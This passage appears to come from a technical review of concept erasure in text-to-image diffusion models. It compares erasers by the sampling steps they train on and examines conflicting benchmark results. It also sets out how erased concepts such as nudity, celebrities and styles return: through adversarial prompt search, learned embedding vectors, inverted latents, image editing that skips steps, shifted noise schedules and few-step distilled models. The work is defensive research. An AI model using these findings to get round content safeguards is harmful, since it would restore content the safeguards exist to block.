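| Artist Sketch → Bricks | 82% | 50% | 38% | 42% |
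| Bricks → Byzantine | 2% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Cartoon → Cold Warm | 100% | 66% | 88% | 72% |
| Color Fantasy → Comic Etch | 26% | 76% | 34% | 32% |
| Comic Etch → Crayon | 60% | 72% | 34% | 46% |
| Cubism → Dadaism | 42% | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| Picasso → Cartoon | 0% | 52% | 22% | 4% |
| Average | 45% | 55% | 37% | 31% |

This is the most direct comparison of early and late training in the four papers. Late training did better for five replacements and early training for two, sometimes by a wide margin. Late training removed Picasso's style completely but had no effect on the cartoon style. The cartoon style's intended replacement was a style called Cold Warm, and if that is mainly a colour scheme, theory would predict that an early range works better. Because each style was paired with only one replacement, the results can't separate the effect of the style from the effect of its replacement.

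The custom range has a modest advantage over all steps. It was better in four cases, equal in one and worse in two. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 images each, so the difference between 32% and 34% may be a single image. The rates after fifty updates show how quickly the model forgets, not how thoroughly it could forget with longer training.

The celebrity tests give the clearest sign that the steps selected depend on the replacement. Prompt switching selected steps 5 to 35 to replace Angelina Jolie with Vin Diesel, and steps 20 to 45 to replace her with Jennifer Lopez. The earlier start for Vin Diesel fits the theory of separation, which predicts that a replacement who looks very different has to change the picture's broad structure. Two other pairs followed the same pattern, with steps 8 to 35 selected for replacing George W. Bush with Michael Jackson and steps 18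 to 45 for replacing Colin Powell with Barack Obama.

For all four pairs, training on the custom range lowered the CLIP similarity to the erased person's name more than training on all steps did. The average advantage was 0.006 at the first checkpoint and 0.002 at a later one, by which point the total reductions were between 0.03 and 0.09. Training on the custom range seems to speed up forgetting, but most of its advantage disappears as training continues. A comparison with deliberately wrong ranges would show whether the choice of steps matters for faces.

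Choosing a range by prompt switching also takes work, because a person or a classifier has to judge which of the two prompts each image matches. Mola and colleagues found CLIP unreliable for this. Comparing the two prompts' cross-attention maps didn't work either, because objects tend to be in the middle of the picture under both prompts. Miao and colleagues' diffusion classifier avoids prompt switching.

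### Why early and late training can both work

The methods also differ in whether they name a replacement for the erased concept. ANT and KSCU, which avoid the early steps, push the sample away from a concept without naming a replacement. TRCE and SPARE, which train on early steps at least some of the time, push it towards a named one. This could explain much of the disagreement over early steps. Li and colleagues argue that pushing away without a replacement can throw the sample off course when noise is high, whereas a named replacement, such as clothed people, gives it a definite target. At lower noise, the rest of the picture limits where either kind of push can take the sample.

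No experiment has isolated this difference. KSCU is a partial counterexample, since it trained on the first 70% of steps without a replacement and its images stayed intact. Zhang and colleagues describe another version of KSCU with a chosen replacement, which turned a bird into a balloon and Van Gogh's style into a sketch. Training each version once on early steps and once on late steps would separate the effect of the replacement from the effect of timing.

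Spillover between steps further reduces the remaining differences. ANT needs an explicit loss to keep the early predictions from changing. KSCU has no such loss, so training it from step 15 probably also changes what the model does before step 15. TRCE's first stage acts throughout sampling. An eraser may therefore work partly through changes at steps outside its training range, whether earlier or later. The training range will remain a poor guide to where an eraser acts until researchers measure how much each edited model's predictions change at every step.

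### Disagreements between evaluations

Published scores aren't enough to determine which method is best. Li and colleagues report an FID of 14.4 for ANT after erasing nudity, close to the original model's 14.0, but Zhang and colleagues measure 25.4. Both groups edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and calculated FID on 30,000 captions, and their scores for ESD are similar, at 15.1 and 15.4. The difference for ANT therefore probably comes from how each group trained it, which could be sensitive to its settings or to the choice of weights.

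The gap is far larger for celebrities. Zhang and colleagues find that after erasing 50 of them with ANT, only 0.2% of the remaining celebrities are still recognisable, while Li and colleagues report 88.1% after erasing 100. Zhang and colleagues may have trained a single model on all 50 names instead of merging separate modules. Most fine-tuning methods also scored low in their test, with 0.4% for ESD and 26.4% for KSCU.

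Reported results for ESD vary just as much on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of styles and objects. Mola and colleagues report 44.2% accuracy for recognising styles after ESD erases an object, while Zhang and colleagues report 96.3%. SPARE's lead over ESD on that benchmark would look much smaller with Zhang's figure.

The attack success rates, 0.7% against TRCE and 47.2% against KSCU, also don't show that TRCE is safer. Both tests use UnlearnDiffAtk, a tool that searches for prompts to defeat an eraser. Chen and colleagues test TRCE on a fixed set of 142 prompts from the tool, while Zhang and colleagues use it to generate new attacks, apparently against each edited model in turn. An attack tailored to one model is much harder to resist.

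Comparisons within Zhang's evaluation are more reliable, and they don't all favour KSCU. ANT removed 99.9% of nudity and let through 5.3% of attacks, but its FID was much higher. ANT starts erasing at step 7 and KSCU at step 15, so these results would fit a trade-off in which earlier training erases more but also does more damage. However, the two methods also change different weights, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of weights can matter more than the choice of steps.

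## Why erasure limited to some steps lets the concept return

An eraser that acts at only some steps can fail to remove a concept in three ways. It can start too late, after earlier steps have determined that the image will contain the concept. It can stop too early, so that later steps bring the concept back. Or sampling can skip the steps where the eraser acts, as when a user starts from an existing picture instead of from noise. Erasers that act at every step can also fail, so timing isn't always the cause.

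### Starting too late

Once a latent contains enough of a concept, the network keeps developing it even without a prompt, so an eraser that only withholds the concept's name has little effect from that point on. The removal test by Sammani and colleagues measures how late such an eraser can start and still work.

Stronger erasers can start later, but how much later varies widely. In the handover test by Lu and colleagues, each eraser takes over from the original model after 5 or 10 of 50 steps. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over ten kinds of object. For the original model, the figure was 78.0%.

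| Eraser | Active at all steps | From step 5 | From step 10 | Other concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |

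(The task-vector method trains a model to draw the concept more readily, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that revive the concept and trains against them. UCE is the closed-form edit of the cross-attention weights, and RECE repeats such edits.)

The first five steps account for nearly all of the leak with ESD-u, whereas with STEREO five steps hardly matter but ten do. One eraser can therefore still remove the concept from a half-formed image when another no longer can, so a commitment point measured by dropping the prompt is only a rough guide to when an eraser must start.

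The training data may matter here, as well as whether an eraser destroys a concept or steers around it. Gradient ascent and the task vector train on 500 pictures of the concept with noise added, so they change the model's predictions for latents that already contain the concept. ESD trains on latents from the edited model, which contain less of the concept as training succeeds, and closed-form edits use no latents. An eraser meant to start late should probably train on half-formed images of the concept.

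KSCU removed less nudity when Zhang and colleagues delayed its training range, and a late start may also explain that result. But KSCU's weights act at every step, so the handover test imitates a late start more closely.

### Stopping too early

An eraser that hides a word for the first steps and then restores the user's prompt runs the opposite risk, that the concept will still appear when the word is added late. Sammani and colleagues' insertion test measures this risk because it also adds the concept late. Judging by their results for accessories in Stable Diffusion 2.1, an eraser that hid the word until about step 27 of 50 would let through about half of the accessories, and one that stopped at step 10 would probably let through more than 70%.

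The risk that a concept returns is greatest for fine distinctions. Judging by the prompt switches that Mola and colleagues tried, an eraser would have to continue past the halfway point of sampling to turn dogs into foxes, whereas five steps would be enough to turn a red apple green.

Fine-tuning only on early steps can leave a style in place for the same reason. This happened with Picasso's style when Mola and colleagues compared training ranges, but for the cartoon style, training on early steps worked better than training on late ones.

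Stopping erasure early weakened the removal of nudity a lot for spectral nullification but only a little for SAFREE, probably because SAFREE's filtered prompt gives the model something else to draw.

Erasing a coarse concept therefore has to start early, though it may be able to stop early too. Erasure of a fine concept can start later but has to continue into later steps. A style that changes both the overall colours and the brushwork has to be erased from the early steps through to the late ones, so there is little to gain from restricting the steps.

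### Sampling that skips the eraser's steps

Many image-editing tools add noise to an existing picture and then run only the remaining steps. If a tool adds noise up to t = 500, a 50-step run starts at step 25, so an eraser that acts only in steps 0 to 9, or 0 to 25, never acts. The run also skips steps 15 to 25 of KSCU's training range for nudity, but none of its range for styles.

Some software may instead count steps from wherever the run starts. A filter meant for the first nine steps would then also run during an edit, but at noise levels its designers never tested. Defining the range by timestep makes the behaviour predictable, though it doesn't make up for the steps that the edit skips.

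The handover test comes closest to measuring this problem, because the edited model never runs the early steps. UCE let through 62.1% of concepts when it skipped ten of those steps, even though its edit is not limited to certain steps. An edit that starts at step 25 would probably let through more. An eraser restricted to early steps would do even worse, but none of these tests uses one.

The severity of the leak depends on whether the source picture already shows the concept. If it does, the user gains little by reproducing it, although a new pose or setting could still do harm. If it doesn't, the prompt has to add the concept after step 25, which is usually too late for anything that changes the layout. Accessories and other small features can still appear, and an eraser that acts only in the early steps won't stop them.

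A concept can disappear even when sampling starts from a noised picture of it. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of editing in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* to make safe training images. They add a moderate amount of noise to an unsafe picture and denoise it with a safe prompt, which keeps the layout but removes the concept. A prompt for something else can therefore do some of the erasing, as it did in the prompt-switching experiments.

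The obvious defence is to make the eraser cover the steps that an edit uses. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) does this for flow-matching models, which include rectified-flow models such as FLUX. At every step in the editing range, it measures how far the model's prediction points along the difference between the unwanted concept and an anchor.

### Leaks from erasers that act at every step

Some leaks that look like timing failures are caused by the input. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested three erasers with inputs other than ordinary prompts. They erased ten kinds of animal and vehicle from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to check for them. One type of input was a vector that takes the place of a word and is learned from pictures of the concept. With vectors learned on the edited models, the concept appeared in 56% to 91% of images, compared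 with 15% to 27% for prompts that named it. The erasers were active throughout, so the choice of steps doesn't explain these leaks.

Another input was a starting latent calculated from an existing picture, which the sampler then tends to rebuild. Unlike the partly noised pictures above, these latents are at full noise, and sampling passes through every step. The table shows how often the concept appeared with an empty prompt, before and after a remedy that Weng and colleagues propose.

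| Eraser | Prompt naming the concept | Latent from edited model | With remedy | Latent from original model | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 92.9% | 35.1% | 57.3% | 29.0% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 94.9% | 54.5% | 95.2% | 54.7% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 94.4% | 42.2% | 79.0% | 37.9% |

Weng and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that the erasers break the link between words and images without removing the concept. The results for latents calculated with the edited model are weak evidence for this. DDIM sampling is deterministic, so running it backwards and then forwards through the same network should roughly restore any picture, even one the network would never generate from random noise.

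Latents calculated with the original model make a better test, because the edited model must then rebuild the picture with different predictions. With an empty prompt, the concept still appeared 95% of the time under UCE, which makes sense if UCE's edit affects the concept's name and leaves the empty prompt almost unchanged. When the prompt named the concept, the rate fell to 34.7%, because the name triggers the erasure.

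The remedy acts at a single sampling step. It uses cross-attention to find the part of the latent that matches the concept, replaces that part with fresh noise, and continues sampling with the edited model. This returns the region to a state before the concept formed, so an eraser can start late if it first discards what has formed there.

Weng and colleagues apply the remedy at t = 781, or step 10 of 50. In the supplement to the conference version (2026), they explain that acting much earlier disrupts the structure of the whole image, while acting much later leaves too few steps, so the new region blends badly and parts of the concept remain. The noise schedule may also explain the poor blending. At t = 781 the latent has a noise weight of about 0.98, so a patch of pure noise fits in well, but at t = 481, the latest step they tried, the weight is only about 0.84.

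The remedy still leaves the concept in a third to a half of the images in the hardest setting. With UCE, the share of images containing trucks fell from 95% to 27%, but the share containing cars fell only from 98% to 82%. The surroundings may partly explain why cars remain, since a gap in the middle of a road is a likely place for a car.

Lu and colleagues also tested adding fresh noise after each sampling step. Noise can change what earlier steps had settled, so it could undo the effect of an eraser that had already stopped. In their test, however, the erasers acted throughout sampling. The classifier recognised the concept in 27.7% of cases for ESD-u, 30.7% for ESD-x and 21.9% for UCE, but only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO.

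They explain the leak with a proof sketch. Suppose that the edited model still responds to the concept in some region of latents, and that sampling without added noise avoids this region. Adding random noise gives the sampler some chance of entering any region near its path. If the sampler enters the region where the model still responds, the model can generate the concept, so the probability of a leak is above zero.

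The argument doesn't show how large that probability is. It also depends on a deterministic sampler never reaching the region, but that sampler's starting latent is random and could in principle lead almost anywhere. The practical question is how much more often the noisy sampler reaches the region than the deterministic one does.

The measured rates don't settle this either, because Lu and colleagues made 24 images per prompt and kept the one CLIP scored as closest to the concept. If each image independently had ESD-u's normal 1.0% chance of leaking the concept, there would be a 21% chance of at least one leak among the 24. With standard samplers that add a moderate amount of noise, the leak rates for ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE are 13% to 21%. If those figures come from single images, even a routine change of sampler weakens these erasers considerably.

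### When the noise schedule shifts

A range of steps chosen for one model can cover very different noise levels in another. Flow-matching models mix image and noise in a straight line, with a noise level t that falls from 1 to 0:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Many of them then shift the noise levels that the sampler visits:

t′ = s · t / (1 + (s − 1) · t)

With s = 3, the halfway step is at noise level 0.75 instead of 0.5. Rearranging the formula shows that the shift multiplies the ratio of noise to signal by s at every step:

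t′ / (1 − t′) = s · t / (1 − t)

Developers use the shift mainly for large images, which need more noise to hide the same content. For comparison, the last two columns show where Stable Diffusion's 50-step run reaches the same ratio of noise to signal.

| Steps done (of 50) | Noise level, no shift | Noise level, s = 3 | Stable Diffusion step, no shift | Stable Diffusion step, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
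| 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 4 | Before step 0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 13 | 2 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 20 | 7 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 32 | 16 |
| 35 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 43 | 28 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 49 | 45 |

An eraser that covers Stable Diffusion's first 10 steps acts until the noise is about five times as strong as the signal. A flow-matching model reaches that ratio after about 8 steps without a shift and about 19 steps with a shift of s = 3. Stopping the eraser at step 10 in the shifted model would be too early, because Stable Diffusion passes that noise level at step 2.

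Matching the noise levels is still not enough to transfer a range of steps from one model to another. The shift alone would make concepts settle later in the run, but Sammani and colleagues found that a prompt had to introduce them earlier in rectified-flow models. Many concepts apparently settle at higher noise levels in these models than in Stable Diffusion. That would fit the theory, since a difference spread over more numbers remains detectable under more noise.

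Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EraseAnything++* that FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, because it processes words and image patches together. Older erasers that edit those layers can't be carried over directly and tend to leave traces of the concept. Acting at more steps would not fix this leak. Concept energy would also need a new definition for FLUX, since the existing one depends on cross-attention.

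### Models that sample in a few steps

Some models generate an image in one to eight steps. Developers make them by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce in a few large steps what a teacher produces in many small ones. Patel and colleagues compared the intermediate images with the final one and found that a distilled model settles on its final image within the first few steps, while its teacher does so much more gradually.

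Such a model gives a step-restricted eraser few steps to choose from. With s = 3 and steps evenly spaced before the shift, a four-step sampler runs the network at noise levels of 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5. An eraser that skipped only the first step would skip a quarter of the run. In a one-step model, the eraser must act at that step or not at all.

Erasers that act at every step also work less well in these models, as Ziv and Sharif (2026) found in *Haste Makes Waste?*. They compared two students with their teachers on 1,000 explicit prompts. The table shows how often NudeNet detected nudity.

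| Model | Steps | Unedited | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 28 | 24.3% | 8.2% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 4 | 32.3% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 22.5% |
| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 50 | 25.6% | 5.7% | 8.2% | 21.1% |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 4 | 32.8% | 8.4% | 16.3% | 27.8% |

Part of the gap exists before any erasure, because the unedited students produce more nudity than their teachers. ESD removed nearly as large a share of the nudity from FLUX Dev's student (74%) as from FLUX Dev itself (78%). UCE removed a larger share from SD3.5 Turbo than from its teacher. The clearest drop is with EraseAnything, which removed 39% from SD3.5 Large but only 7% from Turbo.

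The number of steps has some effect even without distillation. When Ziv and Sharif cut FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16, nudity rose from 25.6% to 28.1% in the unedited model and from 8.2% to 10.0% after erasure with EraseAnything. The effect was smaller in SD3.5 Large.

Training for speed doesn't seem to work directly against erasure, since the weight changes that the two require were almost unrelated. The paper proposes two other explanations. The first is that heavily distilled models are fragile. A small change to the weights altered the predictions of SD3.5 Turbo about 2.3 times as much as those of its teacher, and the few-step models were especially sensitive at high noise.

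The second concerns the direction that ESD and its successors subtract, which is the difference between the predictions with and without the concept's name. Many students learn to imitate guided sampling in a single pass, so their prediction for a prompt already includes guidance. If v is the student's prediction, v₀ the teacher's, and α the guidance scale, then

v(c) − v(∅) ≈ α · [v₀(c) − v₀(∅)] + [v₀(∅) − v(∅)]

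The first term is a longer version of the teacher's direction. The second is the change in the unconditional prediction, which distillation affects only indirectly. In SD3.5 Turbo, the result was longer than the teacher's direction and pointed in a very different direction (cosine similarity 0.30).

Ziv and Sharif mainly blame the built-in guidance, but in this formula guidance can only lengthen the direction, so the turn must come from the unconditional prediction or from errors in the approximation. Their own test is also evidence against guidance as the main cause. When they trained EraseAnything with guidance effectively turned off, the nudity left in the FLUX student rose from 16.3% to 26.3%.

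Patel and colleagues find a different mismatch in methods that train a model to prefer safe images over unsafe ones. These methods compare errors in the predicted noise, which is a poor measure of what some few-step models will generate. Their alternative compares the finished images that the model predicts from neighbouring noise levels, and trains the model so that these predictions agree for safe images and disagree for unwanted ones. The training takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card and, by their account, works about as well as erasing the concept from the teacher and distilling again.

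Ziv and Sharif's eraser, DICE, changes the noise levels used in training. ESD normally trains on latents from the model's own sampling run, which in a few-step model are mostly at high noise, where the model is most fragile. DICE instead generates finished images of the concept, adds noise at levels drawn evenly from the whole range, and trains on the noised images. It also penalises any departure from the student's original predictions. DICE reduced nudity to 3.2% in SD3.5 Turbo and 5.3% in the FLUX student, lower than ESD achieved in their teachers, with little loss of image quality.

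Going back to training on latents from the model's own run reduced nudity further in both models, to 2.7% and 1.3%, but noticeably lowered image quality. Training at high noise can therefore erase a concept from a few-step model, but it degrades other images more. DICE avoids much of that damage by training mostly at noise levels that a four-step sampler never uses. This can work only because the model uses the same weights at every noise level.
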